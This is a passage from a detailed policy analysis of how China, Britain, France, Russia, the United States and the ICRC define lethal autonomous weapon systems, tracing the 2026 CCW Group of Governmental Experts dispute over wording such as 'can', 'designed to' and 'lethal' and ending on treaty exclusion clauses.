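The third condition is the easiest for a weapons designer to avoid. A swarm of armed drones could meet the other four by carrying explosives, needing no human, attacking everyone in an area and inventing tactics that its makers never foresaw. But if the engineers add a radio command that recalls the swarm, it can be terminated and is no longer a lethal autonomous weapon system in China's sense. The characteristics that Kania quotes do not require the command to work when an enemy jams the radio, or require anyone to be watching the swarm and ready to send the command.

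Almost any armed force would want to be able to stop its own weapons, since one that nobody can stop may attack the troops who launched it. Wyatt notes that China's definition excludes the Phalanx, an American ship's gun that fires automatically, because a human overseer can override it. He thinks it highly unlikely that a state would deploy a weapon it could not deactivate. Some governments may eventually require an off-switch by law. A US Senate committee has approved draft rules under which autonomous weapons must "include methods for intervention or termination", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A weapon that complied with those rules could not meet China's definition.

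Some weapons in service cannot be stopped after launch, including many missiles. A definition based on that condition alone would therefore cover many existing weapons, but no existing weapon meets all five conditions.

### What a ban on such weapons would add

International humanitarian law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a military target, and every weapon with China's fourth characteristic is one of these. A weapon must have all the listed characteristics to meet China's definition, so a ban on using such weapons would not outlaw anything that is lawful today. Wyatt raises this overlap with existing law when discussing the fourth characteristic, and the same objection applies to any definition that requires a weapon to be unlawful.

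A new treaty can still be useful where the law already forbids using a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, added inspections and bans on production and stockpiling to the Geneva Protocol's ban on use. China's 2018 proposal included none of these measures and was limited to use, the one activity that existing law already covers.

China has twice cited a more favourable precedent, the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons. The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and states agreed to it before such lasers had become common in any army. Supporters of a narrow definition can fairly argue that governments find it easier to give up weapons they do not yet rely on. But several countries had already developed blinding lasers by 1995, and a Chinese manufacturer was showing one at arms fairs that year. The protocol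 therefore banned a weapon that armies could have bought, whereas no army has been offered an indiscriminate, unstoppable weapon that teaches itself.

Kania also warns that a ban on weapons with the five characteristics could be symbolic and implicitly legitimize every autonomous weapon without them. A manufacturer could advertise a radar-hunting munition as outside the internationally agreed definition. Humanitarian law would still govern how an army used such a munition, but campaigners would find it harder to argue for new limits.

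### Acceptable and unacceptable systems

Four years later, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) used the five characteristics to describe only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, rather than the whole subject. It proposes that states prohibit these weapons and regulate a second group of "acceptable" ones. The paper also makes clear that a weapon must meet every condition to be banned, because the proposed legal ban covers systems "with all of the five characteristics". It adds that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons are "not limited to" these five, so a later draft could add a sixth condition and narrow the ban further.

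An acceptable system may have a high degree of autonomy but is "always under human control". People can suspend it "at any time", and it complies with the principles of humanitarian law. China wanted countries to choose measures for these weapons "based on their own national situation".

Many weapons fit neither description. For example, a radar-hunting munition that its crew cannot recall does not count as unacceptable, because it attacks only radars that match its library and it does not learn. It does not count as acceptable either, because people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. China proposed no rule for weapons between the two groups. It may have meant the lists as a first sketch, since it asked for "more specific evaluation criteria" on autonomy and evolution and said that the classification would not hamper further discussion of the definition.

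The 2022 paper improved on the earlier one by treating highly autonomous weapons as something states should regulate and by not repeating that the ban should apply only to use. But it kept the same threshold for prohibition. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* concludes that systems with substantial autonomy could still count as compliant, and that responsibility for unlawful attacks would be harder to assign when such a system acted with only limited human involvement. China keeps its legal reviews of new weapons largely secret, about as much as other major powers do, so outsiders would learn little from them.

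### What China was building, and Kania's reading

On the day the Chinese delegation called for a ban, the Chinese air force released details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms. Two years later, *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) described significant Chinese investment in robotics, swarming and machine learning, which built on the country's strength in drones and missiles. But Brookings' summary of the same research, *AI weapons in China’s military innovation*, cautions that nobody could assess with high confidence whether China had fielded weapons with greater autonomy.

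China's diplomatic definition would have excluded a swarm from the air force's contest if the swarm could tell targets apart or its operators could call it back. The Chinese military's own dictionary used a much broader definition. Its 2011 entry for an artificially intelligent weapon describes one that uses AI to automatically "pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets". A weapon that can distinguish enemy targets fails the diplomatic definition's requirement that it kill regardless of targets.

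Kania read China's position as strategic ambiguity, with commitments vague enough to leave its options open. China supported a binding protocol in December 2016, dropped that support in its April 2018 paper, and then called for a ban within days. Kania suggested that the vagueness might let China develop autonomous weapons while appearing to side with those who wanted to prohibit them. It might also put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose governments are more sensitive to public opinion. This would fit the Chinese military's doctrine of "legal warfare", which uses international law to constrain an opponent.

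Kania also gave a reason to think the five characteristics could be an honest description of what Chinese officers fear. The Chinese military prizes centralized control and is reluctant to give even its human officers much freedom, so it probably does not want weapons that escape control. The evidence from 2018 fits both explanations, since a government could have written that paper either because it sincerely rejects uncontrollable weapons or because it only wants to look restrained. Either way, the proposed ban would not have required China to give up any weapon it was known to be building.

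In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) surveyed official, military and academic writing inside China. They found that China uses ambiguity strategically to balance international cooperation with national security, but also that Chinese writers actively debate military ethics and insist on human control led by the Communist Party.

### Britain's test of understanding

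A single condition can make a definition just as demanding if it is hard enough to meet. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction". The ministry expected the system's overall activity to be predictable, although its individual actions might not be. For example, a commander might tell such a system to keep a road open and leave it to work out how.

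None of the six test systems understands an intention in that sense. The ship's gun measures an object's speed and course and fires if they match its settings. The radar-hunting munition compares signals with a library. Wyatt thinks the British test comes close to requiring general artificial intelligence with some self-awareness and fails to account for the weapons states are developing.

Britain had several weapons that a broader definition would have covered. Royal Navy ships carried the Phalanx. The Royal Air Force had the Brimstone missile, whose original version could use its own radar to search an area for armoured vehicles. BAE Systems had unveiled Taranis, an experimental stealth drone for testing how much of a combat mission an aircraft could carry out by itself. Under the 2011 test, British ministers could truthfully say that the country had no autonomous weapons and planned none.

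The definition came from a military doctrine document, not a treaty proposal, so the ministry may have had no negotiation in mind. It still affected Britain's position once the talks in Geneva began, because ministers used it to explain what they were ruling out. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI criticized the definition for differing from those of other governments and asked for a new one.

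Advances in AI also make this kind of test unstable. A language model can now turn a general instruction into a plan, and lawyers could argue about whether it "understands" the instruction. A weapon carrying such a model might meet the British test, while a much older gun that kills just as automatically would not.

### France and weapons of the future

In the first years of the talks, France said that lethal autonomous weapon systems did not yet exist. In a paper for the 2016 meeting, it described them as future systems that would operate with no human supervision and no link of any kind to the military chain of command. A weapon with a single radio channel to headquarters would therefore not have met the French description. Similarly, a weapon with an off-switch does not meet China's.

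Like Britain, France was developing a stealth drone. The drone, called nEUROn, was a European project led by the French aircraft maker Dassault, and it first flew in December 2012. French warships and aircraft also carried missiles that homed in on targets without further guidance. None of these met the French description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, because officers remained in contact with the platforms that carried or launched them.

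Other governments made similar statements. According to VCDNP (2018), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, none of the ninety states at the 2015 meeting in Geneva said that it was actively pursuing fully autonomous weapons. These statements were of limited value without an agreed meaning of "fully autonomous", because a government could build a weapon that hunted for radars and still make the same statement in good faith.

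France kept the core of its early position when it joined Germany and other European states in a 2022 proposal. According to *CCW Report*, Reaching Critical Will's newsletter on the talks, they wanted to outlaw fully autonomous lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". Hardly any weapon fits that description, because an officer who orders a launch places the weapon within a chain of command. For all other autonomous weapons, the European proposal went further than China's, which left the measures for acceptable systems to each country. The Europeans wanted states to commit to appropriate human control, human responsibility and accountability, and steps to reduce risk.

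### Russia and the word "ordnance"

Russia narrowed its definition by excluding munitions. Russia (2018) told the Group that its defence ministry defined an autonomous weapons system as unmanned equipment "that is not a munition" and that carries out its tasks under remote control, autonomously or both. In 2024 Russia gave the UN Secretary-General a narrower definition, under which a lethal autonomous weapon system is a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance", intended to carry out combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator".

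Russia's exclusion of ordnance matters because many of the weapons with the most freedom to find their own targets are munitions. A loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes, so it is classed with missiles and shells. Russia's wording therefore leaves out both the radar-hunting munition and the fire-and-forget missile. The ship's gun and the sentry gun are not ordnance, but each involves an operator, so they don't qualify either. Of the six test systems, only the updated drone could qualify, and only if it dropped a bomb and flew home, because Russia could call it ordnance if it crashed into its target.

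Russia was building up its drone force when it took this position. According to AFPC's *The Rise of Russia's Hi-Tech Military*, it had more than 2,100 unmanned aircraft in about 2019 and expected to add more than 300 short-range ones a year. Its delegation also asked the Group not to discuss unmanned aircraft in connection with autonomous weapons. By October 2025 Russia was launching roughly 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities in a month, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Most fly to coordinates that people have chosen, but the paper also identifies Russia's V2U as the fielded drone that comes closest to full autonomy. The V2U dives into its target, so "other than ordnance" would exclude it too.

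Russia stated one of its motives plainly in 2018. It wrote that if the Group defined these weapons only by the functions of identifying and striking a target, "we would have to include the already available highly automated war systems". It argued that such systems select their targets properly, comply with humanitarian law and often outperform a human controller, and that they "should be maintained".

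Russia's 2024 submission is hard to reconcile with its own definition. It recommended that an operator continuously monitor an autonomous weapon, and said the weapon's control system should let an operator or a higher-level control system intervene, up to complete deactivation. A weapon built and used this way would hardly operate "without any involvement of the operator", as the definition requires. Russia also saw no convincing reason for immediate restrictions, so even a weapon that met the definition would have faced no new rule.

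### The American directive

The United States, which also opposed a ban, adopted a definition that covers weapons it has used for decades. Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from November 2012, classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The January 2023 revision dropped the word "human" but otherwise kept the test. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override.

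The United States explained in 2024 that it had based its definition of autonomous weapons on a survey of its own practice, and that it wanted the definition to cover weapons such as the Phalanx, a ship's gun, and Aegis, a naval air defence system. The definition also covers sentry guns and loitering munitions that find their own radar targets. Fire-and-forget missiles fall into a separate "semi-autonomous" category, for weapons that engage only targets a human has selected.

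The boundary between those two categories depends partly on how people use a weapon. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a paper for the Group, counts a homing missile that finds its target only after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the target they chose. If a crew fires such a missile at a warship on an empty sea, the only ship it can find is the one they chose. If they fire it into a crowded strait, it may have to select among several ships, and the case for calling it semi-autonomous becomes much weaker.

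The Pentagon could define these weapons so broadly because the directive does not ban anything the definition covers. It requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to approve some weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive that review for urgent military need. The directive also exempts several categories, including cyber operations, mines and munitions that an operator guides by hand. Russia's 2018 list of exemptions repeats the last two almost word for word, along with unguided munitions and unexploded ordnance.

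American officials opposed any use of the definition for a ban. In a 2017 paper, they argued that the Group did not need a working definition, and that nobody should write one to describe "weapons that should be banned". By 2024 they accepted that the lack of agreement on what the weapons were had become an obstacle. The United States, Britain and five other countries had by then proposed draft articles under which autonomous weapons must not be designed to target civilians, to cause invariably excessive civilian harm or to conduct attacks for which commanders would not be responsible. Humanitarian law already rules out nearly all of this, so the redundancy objection applies to the American proposal as well as the Chinese one. Each country could have kept its weapons under its own proposal, because China's definition covers almost nothing and the American prohibitions, despite a broad definition,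 add little to existing law.

The directive's definition is broad, yet it remains unclear whether the United States has such weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) states that the country "is not known to currently have LAWS in its inventory". The primer excludes weapons that an operator supervises and can halt, although the directive counts these as autonomous too. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the directive's review.

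The definition may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. CSIS urged the Pentagon to extend the definition to software that selects targets and directs other weapons to strike them. The extended definition would cover the target-recommending software among the test systems once that software could send out the drones itself, but not as long as a human approves each target.

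### The Red Cross definition

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law and has no weapons to protect, chose a definition close to the American one. It covers any weapon with autonomy in its "critical functions", which Wyatt describes as selecting, acquiring, tracking and attacking targets. The ship's gun, the radar-hunting munition and the sentry gun set to fire on its own all qualify. The ICRC openly accepted that its definition covers some existing weapons, and regarded them as useful evidence of how people keep control over such systems in practice.

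A broad definition served both the ICRC, which wanted new law, and the United States, which did not. In 2021 the ICRC called for new binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people, and would limit where, when and against what armed forces could use the rest. This approach removes some of the pressure for a narrow definition. A navy, for example, need not fear that the definition covers its missile defences if the attached rules allow it to keep using them at sea against incoming missiles.

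### What comparisons of the definitions found

In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard compared the official definitions of states and international organizations, including the ICRC and NATO. They found that the definitions focus on different aspects of the weapons and so lead to different approaches to the legal and ethical problems, which makes it harder to agree on regulation. They identified four aspects that a definition should address: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and the purpose of use. They also proposed their own definition, meant to be value-neutral, under which an autonomous weapon may be able to learn but does not have to, and humans may still have some control over it. A weapon could therefore count as autonomous without meeting China's second, third or fifth condition.

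Wyatt found that the most cited definitions have broadly similar wording but diverge when applied to particular weapons. He thought this was partly because governments have political and strategic reasons to keep their own definitions, and he expected the differences to last as long as the debate concerned a ban. He recommended defining autonomous weapons by what the machine does, as the ICRC and the Pentagon had done. The Group reached no agreement in this period. Its *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists ten working papers from governments, with proposals ranging from a new protocol to no further legal measures, but contains no definition.

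### The reasons governments gave

Governments did not openly defend their narrow definitions as a way to protect particular weapons. Russia wanted a definition that allowed for future development and did not undermine peaceful research in robotics and AI. China said the technology has civilian as well as military uses, and warned that a wider discussion would raise more disagreements and make any outcome less likely. It also argued that general restrictions could weaken legitimate defence and the right to use the technology peacefully.

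Concern for civilian research justifies only part of what these governments proposed. China's requirement that the weapon carry a lethal payload already excludes delivery robots and driverless cars. Its other requirements, that the weapon be unstoppable, indiscriminate and able to teach itself, give civilian researchers no added protection, because their machines carry no lethal payload. Russia's exclusion of ordnance does not protect civilian research either.

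A better argument for looking to the future is that a treaty that defines weapons by today's technology may be out of date in ten years. The United States gave the same reason for refusing to define levels of machine intelligence. But a definition can cover future weapons without excluding present ones. The American test covers a gun from the 1980s and would also cover a robot from the 2040s, because it depends on whether the machine can select and engage targets, not on how it does so.

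China's point about reaching an outcome is its strongest, because the countries with the most advanced weapons can block any text. A ban that covered the Phalanx would never have passed. But China could have dropped some of its conditions and still avoided this problem. For example, a ban on weapons that no one can stop once they start selecting targets among people would have let every navy keep its missile defences while prohibiting something an army might plausibly build.

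## "Designed to", "capable of" and "lethal": the 2026 wording dispute

The Group of Governmental Experts began its last week of talks on 31 August 2026 with the paragraph that describes a lethal autonomous weapon system. Most of the changes delegations requested were only a few words long. Some governments wanted the description to depend on what a weapon's makers had designed it to do, and some wanted the description to mention killing. Either change could have excluded some weapons, as similar wording had in earlier treaties.

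### Design wording in earlier treaties

Protocol III of the CCW, agreed in 1980, restricts incendiary weapons such as napalm. For example, it forbids dropping them from aircraft on a military target inside a concentration of civilians. It defines an incendiary weapon as one "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people, and it expressly excludes munitions whose incendiary effects are incidental, such as smoke and signalling shells.

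That definition leaves a gap for white phosphorus, which catches fire on contact with air and can burn through flesh to the bone. It also makes thick white smoke, and armies generally class white phosphorus shells as smoke or illumination rounds. A state can therefore argue that the protocol does not cover the shells, however badly they burn people. American forces fired white phosphorus at insurgents in Fallujah in November 2004 to drive them out of their positions. Israeli forces burst it over crowded parts of Gaza in January 2009, where it burned civilians and set fire to a United Nations compound. Protocol III did not bind either country at the time, but a party to it could have made the same argument.

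The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has stronger wording. It bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", so a state cannot avoid the ban by adding a second function. A laser that blinds people only as a side effect, such as one used against a tank's optical sights, remains lawful.

A 1996 CCW protocol defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person approaches or touches it. Campaigners feared that a government could keep a mine by naming some other main purpose for it, and the 1997 Mine Ban Convention dropped "primarily". The Convention kept "designed", which left a dispute about anti-vehicle mines with fuses so sensitive that a person walking past can set them off. Many parties hold that the Convention bans these mines whatever their makers call them. Others,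 including Britain, hold that the ban depends on whether the makers designed the mine for vehicles or for people.

A definition based on what a weapon is "designed to" do therefore works best when the weapon has one obvious purpose. When a weapon has several purposes, a single adverb can decide how the definition applies to it.

### The opening sentence before the final session

The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and supporting technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" with no human operator intervening in those tasks. Under sub-paragraph B, a system still met this description even if it could be used without killing anyone, for example to destroy an object or cause an injury.

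The Chair revised the text on 5 June 2026 and put it into the draft final report in July. "Functionally integrated" now described only the technological components, and the intervention had to come from "a human operating the system". A new sentence in sub-paragraph A excluded some weapons whose targets people had chosen. Norway called the June version a marked step back from the previous one and objected in particular to the new sentence. In a working paper for the August session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) still defended the description as "workable and principled" and said that it "must not be weakened or reduced in scope".

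Few delegations' written statements are as specific as that paper, so the main source for the final week is a set of machine-generated transcripts on a United Nations website. These are not official records, and they contain mistakes, such as "little force" for "lethal force" in several places. Some of the wording is also an interpreter's translation, including the proposals China and Russia made on the first morning. China read out its second proposal in English that afternoon.

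### Systems spread over several units

The phrase "functionally integrated" mattered because an autonomous weapon need not be a single machine. For example, a computer in a command post might pick targets from a radar's data, and a launcher ten kilometres away might fire at them. None of the three can find and attack a target alone. If the definition covered only single devices, an army could avoid it by dividing the work between several.

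Russia, which had long favoured narrow definitions, wanted a broad one on this point. It told the Group that the text had to cover systems with their attacking parts in one unit and their target selection or command and control in another. It proposed moving "functionally integrated" back in front of "combination", where the December draft had it, and was ready to accept other wording with the same effect.

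Israel had the opposite concern. Its delegate said that weapons often rely on a lot of outside information, and that a loose phrase could make the supplier of that information part of the weapon. One example might be a satellite that sends data to a missile battery. Israel proposed "their integral technological components" instead. Australia did not think the text was meant to cover decision-support systems that only provide information to a weapon. India pointed out that the components are not themselves weapons and may have more peaceful uses than military ones, and asked for a separate paragraph to protect civilian research.

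The Chair's replacement, "operate together", probably covers the radar, computer and launcher. Brazil said the phrase still covered systems that are not contained in one physical space, and Pakistan accepted it on the understanding that it covered components in separate units. Bangladesh feared that it could create uncertainty about networked systems whose parts perform different functions.

Among the test systems, the point matters most for the software that recommends targets. If an army connects this software to armed drones and removes human approval of each target, the software and the drones operate together as one autonomous weapon, even if the drones could not find a target without the software. Under Israel's wording, the army could have argued that the software was an outside input.

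### "Can" or "designed to"

India and Israel asked the Group to replace "can" with "designed to". Israel argued that weapons are defined by design because design better reflects intended use, which matters when lawyers review a new weapon. It also thought that using words already agreed in the CCW's protocols would make the text clearer and easier to implement. India did not treat the change as a red line. It distinguished "designed to" from "primarily designed" in Protocol III, a phrase it said had led to differing views and litigation.

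Their proposal responds to a real difficulty, since a definition based on ability alone might cover equipment that no one regards as a weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, China gave the example that afternoon of an autonomous system whose main function is to mark targets or light up a battlefield, but which could hit and kill people in extreme circumstances. But a flare that falls on a soldier has not identified and selected that soldier as a target, so the rest of the definition already excludes it.

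Switzerland cautioned that "designed to" would shift attention "from what the system can actually do to its stated design purpose". Mexico said wording based on design would exclude a whole range of autonomous weapons, and Ireland called it a loophole. Norway's delegate described design intent as "a very fickle thing to prove", because most weapons are designed to produce some physical effect that can serve different purposes.

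The Chair also opposed the change. He acknowledged that another CCW protocol used such words, but joked that it was "not the protocol that is above my bed at home". He reminded delegates that the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, used by German crews in the Second World War, had proved very effective against tanks. An army may be able to repurpose a modern drone just by installing new software, so the drone's original design is an even poorer guide to its use than the gun's was.

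South Africa proposed a different condition, that a system should "positively identify" its target. It wanted more certainty and thought this would help with accountability. Norway agreed that states should require positive identification but did not want the requirement in the description, because the description would then exclude a weapon that identifies its targets badly. Drafters can make the same mistake with any safety requirement if they put it in a definition instead of an obligation.

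### What "lethal" would have added

The Group's mandate refers to lethal autonomous weapon systems, and several governments wanted the opening sentence to say something about lethality too. Their proposals on 31 August differed more than they first appear to:

- Russia wanted to add "causing death to a person" after "engage a target".
- The United States, India and Israel preferred "with lethal force", and South Korea could accept either phrase.
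- China wanted to say that these weapons are "designed to be used to kill people" and are capable of doing so.

Russia argued that without such a phrase the text would also cover cases in which a weapon damaged only infrastructure, which it considered beyond the Group's mandate. Read literally, though, Russia's wording makes a weapon's status depend on the result of an attack. If one loitering munition destroyed an unattended radar and an identical one killed a radar crew, only the second would meet the definition. Norway objected that nobody could tell whether a weapon met such a definition until someone had fired it. Legal reviews take place before an armed force uses a weapon, so they could not apply this test.

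"With lethal force" avoids that problem if it refers to the kind of force rather than its result. The Chair borrowed a definition from criminal law, where lethal force is force that a reasonable person would consider likely to cause death or serious bodily injury. Australia understood the phrase to require only that the weapon be capable of such force. Pakistan was willing to consider it on the same understanding, as long as sub-paragraph B stayed. India offered to delete sub-paragraph B once the opening sentence mentioned lethal force. That deletion would have removed the clearest protection against a narrow reading.

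Panama asked whether the description would exclude a weapon if a civilian it attacked lost a limb but survived. Austria said that "lethal" is not a category in humanitarian law, which protects people from injury as well as death and also protects civilian objects. Ukraine answered that the same law leaves even basic notions such as violence undefined, and that "the absence of a definition does not mean the absence of a notion". Ukraine was right that lawyers could give the phrase a workable meaning, but that does not explain why the sentence needed it. Switzerland and Brazil both asked the phrase's supporters what exactly they wanted to exclude. South Korea replied that the supporters accepted sub-paragraph B, and so accepted that systems able to damage objects or cause injury belonged in the description, in which case the phrase would have excluded very little.

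China's proposal would have excluded much more, because it made the definition depend on whether a system was designed to be lethal. China repeated the idea in the afternoon with a text that took the word "primarily" from Protocol III and limited the description to cases "where the system is designed primarily to cause death to persons". Under this wording, a state could keep any autonomous weapon whose main purpose was to destroy equipment, even if the equipment usually had a crew.

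### How "can" disappeared and came back

After hearing the proposals, the Chair put a revised sentence on the screen that afternoon. It required the components to "operate together to identify, select and engage a target with lethal force". He said he had added "with lethal force" because some delegations would not accept the paragraph without it. The revised sentence also omitted the word "can", but he did not list that removal among his changes.

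India welcomed the result. Its delegate thought "operate together to" resolved the difference between those who wanted "can" and those who wanted "designed to". Ireland objected because the phrase could be read as referring to a system's design and intent rather than its potential effects. Britain pointed out that a sentence about systems that engage targets with lethal force was inconsistent with sub-paragraph B, which covers uses that kill nobody. Changing the sentence to describe systems that *can* do so would allow both provisions to stand.

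Russia, the United States, Pakistan, France and Bangladesh also wanted the word back, even though Russia had asked for the narrowest wording on death that morning. Russia now preferred "lethal consequences" or "lethal impact", but it wanted the three functions of identifying, selecting and engaging to describe what a system can do. Niger asked the Chair to display both versions in full because they would mean completely different things in French.

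By the end of the day the Chair thought the Group was very close to agreement on "can operate together". No one had resisted the American correction of "human" to "human being". Whether to specify lethal force remained open. Brazil had suggested "physical force" and Switzerland "force", which the United States was willing to consider. The Chair reduced the choice to "with lethal force" or "with force" and asked delegates to continue the discussion over drinks.

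### The rival wordings on the test systems

The table shows how four of the wordings apply to the test systems, including the drone after its software update. All four keep the requirement that the weapon identify, select *and* engage a target without human intervention. The results do not account for the sentence on weapons whose targets people have chosen.

| System | "Can" engage a target | "Designed to" engage a target | "Can" engage "with lethal force" | "Designed primarily to cause death to persons" |
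|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun | Yes | Yes | Arguable | No |
| Fire-and-forget missile | No | No | No | No |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Border sentry gun | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Target-recommending software | No | No | No | No |
| Updated drone | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Arguable |

The missile and the software fall outside every version of the definition because a person selects or approves the target. The ship's gun is hard to classify under "with lethal force" because its shells could easily kill someone, but the missiles it shoots at have nobody on board.

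"Designed to" makes less difference than its critics suggested for weapons built to hunt by themselves. Israel's own proposal would have covered the Harpy, for example, so a wish to protect the Harpy cannot explain why Israel asked for those words. China's version would have excluded the Harpy because the weapon's main purpose is to destroy radars. China bought Harpys in the 1990s, so its wording is consistent with self-interest, but a delegation worried only about weapons that hunt people might have chosen the same words.

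Whether the sentry gun falls under a "designed to" definition depends on how its makers describe it. They deliberately built a mode in which it fires on its own, so it probably qualifies even while its owner keeps that mode switched off. But a manufacturer who wanted to avoid the definition could present the gun as a remote-controlled weapon with an emergency setting. Wording modelled on the blinding laser protocol would prevent this, because firing on its own would only have to be one of the gun's functions.

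The drone meets a "designed to" definition if the army's software update counts as a new design. If only the manufacturer's plans count, it doesn't, and an army could assemble a large force of autonomous weapons from drones that nobody originally designed to be autonomous.

"Can" avoids that question once the update is installed, but leaves a smaller one about whether the drone meets the definition before then. A drone that needs only a download might already seem able to hunt for targets on its own. The more natural reading is that it can't yet, because it lacks the software, which is one of the technological components that have to operate together. Under that reading, a state could store the software separately and install it when war begins.

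### The reading recorded on 4 September

The Chair circulated a revised draft of the whole report on 3 September but asked delegates not to discuss paragraph 25. According to the United Nations transcript, he was "still doing some thinking on that". The next day he showed them the text he wanted to adopt and stated in a formal session how the Group understood it.

In the final paragraph, "is capable of" has the same function as "can" had in the drafts. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair said that the words "govern the whole of what follows, including the manner of engagement". He added that the characterization does not depend on the purpose a system was designed for or on its primary function, and that the Group had considered but not adopted proposals framed in those terms. This ruled out the Indian and Israeli wording and both Chinese versions.

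The paragraph kept the structure of the earlier drafts. Sub-paragraph A deals with who determines the target. The Chair said that sub-paragraph B was based on a system's effects and formed a single package with the opening sentence, so that the characterization includes any system with the stated capability. Sub-paragraph C leaves room for future understandings. The Chair did not mention lethal force. But if the manner of engagement is also a matter of capability, a weapon would only need to be able to use whatever kind of force the paragraph requires, and an attack that killed nobody would not change whether the characterization covers the weapon.

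He then invited comments, and no delegation disputed his reading. Türkiye, the only one to speak, said it would not discuss paragraph 25 but called the characterization descriptive. The Chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets talks continue past a deadline, and reconvened the meeting at 7:30 that evening. The Group adopted its report by consensus that day, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

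The Chair's statement could matter if a later treaty reuses the paragraph. International law allows lawyers to consult a treaty's negotiating record when its wording is ambiguous. If a government claimed that its weapon fell outside the definition because it was designed for something else, the government would have to explain why the Group had rejected that test. It could reply that the statement was the Chair's own account and not part of the adopted text, that tired delegates had let it pass on the last afternoon, and that the report was not a treaty. These replies have some force, but the words "is capable of" support the Chair's reading even without his statement.

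### The November mandate and the undecided legal form

The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister announced a consensus of 128 states on 5 September, before the text was public. The states had agreed on a set of elements for "an instrument", which the Group's mandate required it to prepare "without prejudging its nature". The instrument could become a binding protocol to the CCW, like the one on blinding lasers, or a political declaration that is not legally binding.

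The Chair presented the result to a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Group recommended that the Review Conference in November endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work. Austria told the meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute. It still wanted the parties to use the elements as the basis for negotiating a protocol, and warned that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing.

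Many governments shared Austria's aim, at least in part. On 31 August Brazil had spoken for 39 parties, including France, Germany, Mexico and Pakistan, which considered the June text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument within the CCW. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) gives a higher total, which includes states that had expressed support since September 2025. Supporting negotiations does not always mean supporting a binding treaty. Sri Lanka explicitly asked for one, while Brazil's joint statement referred only to "an instrument".

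Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It said that autonomous weapons had big advantages, that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control over them, and that the Group should remain a forum for discussions. The United States also opposes a new binding instrument, arguing that existing law is sufficient. Türkiye did not want the Group's work to be a step towards a legally binding instrument or the basis for one. Britain wanted a new mandate that could command broad support, and China wanted one that was "mutually acceptable", but neither said in September whether the result should be binding.

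The Review Conference met from 16 to 20 November and did not settle the matter. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. Russia instead accepted wording to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. This lets work continue without deciding the legal form, and every party keeps a veto over the result.

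Because the form of the text is undecided, it is hard to judge how firmly governments support the capability wording. They risk little by supporting it while the text binds nobody. In August, Norway argued for keeping the description broad for now, because states would find it easier to narrow it later than to widen it. But the governments that wanted a narrower description in August can also make that a condition of their agreement to any future treaty.

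## Exclusion clauses and the question of who chose the target

Governments that cannot narrow the opening words of a definition can still try to remove particular weapons with an exclusion clause. Drafters can protect a country's weapons without naming the country or the weapons by listing technical features that those weapons have and most others lack. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 107 states adopted in Dublin in May 2008, has a clause of this sort. The 2026 text on autonomous weapons also has an exclusion, but it depends on what people do before an attack rather than on how a weapon is built.

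### The shells that the cluster munitions ban left out

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, known as submunitions, over a wide area. Some of them fail to explode and kill people who find them months or years later. The Convention bans munitions designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Article 2(2)(c) then excludes any munition that meets all of these conditions:

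- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs down and leaves the submunition unable to fire.

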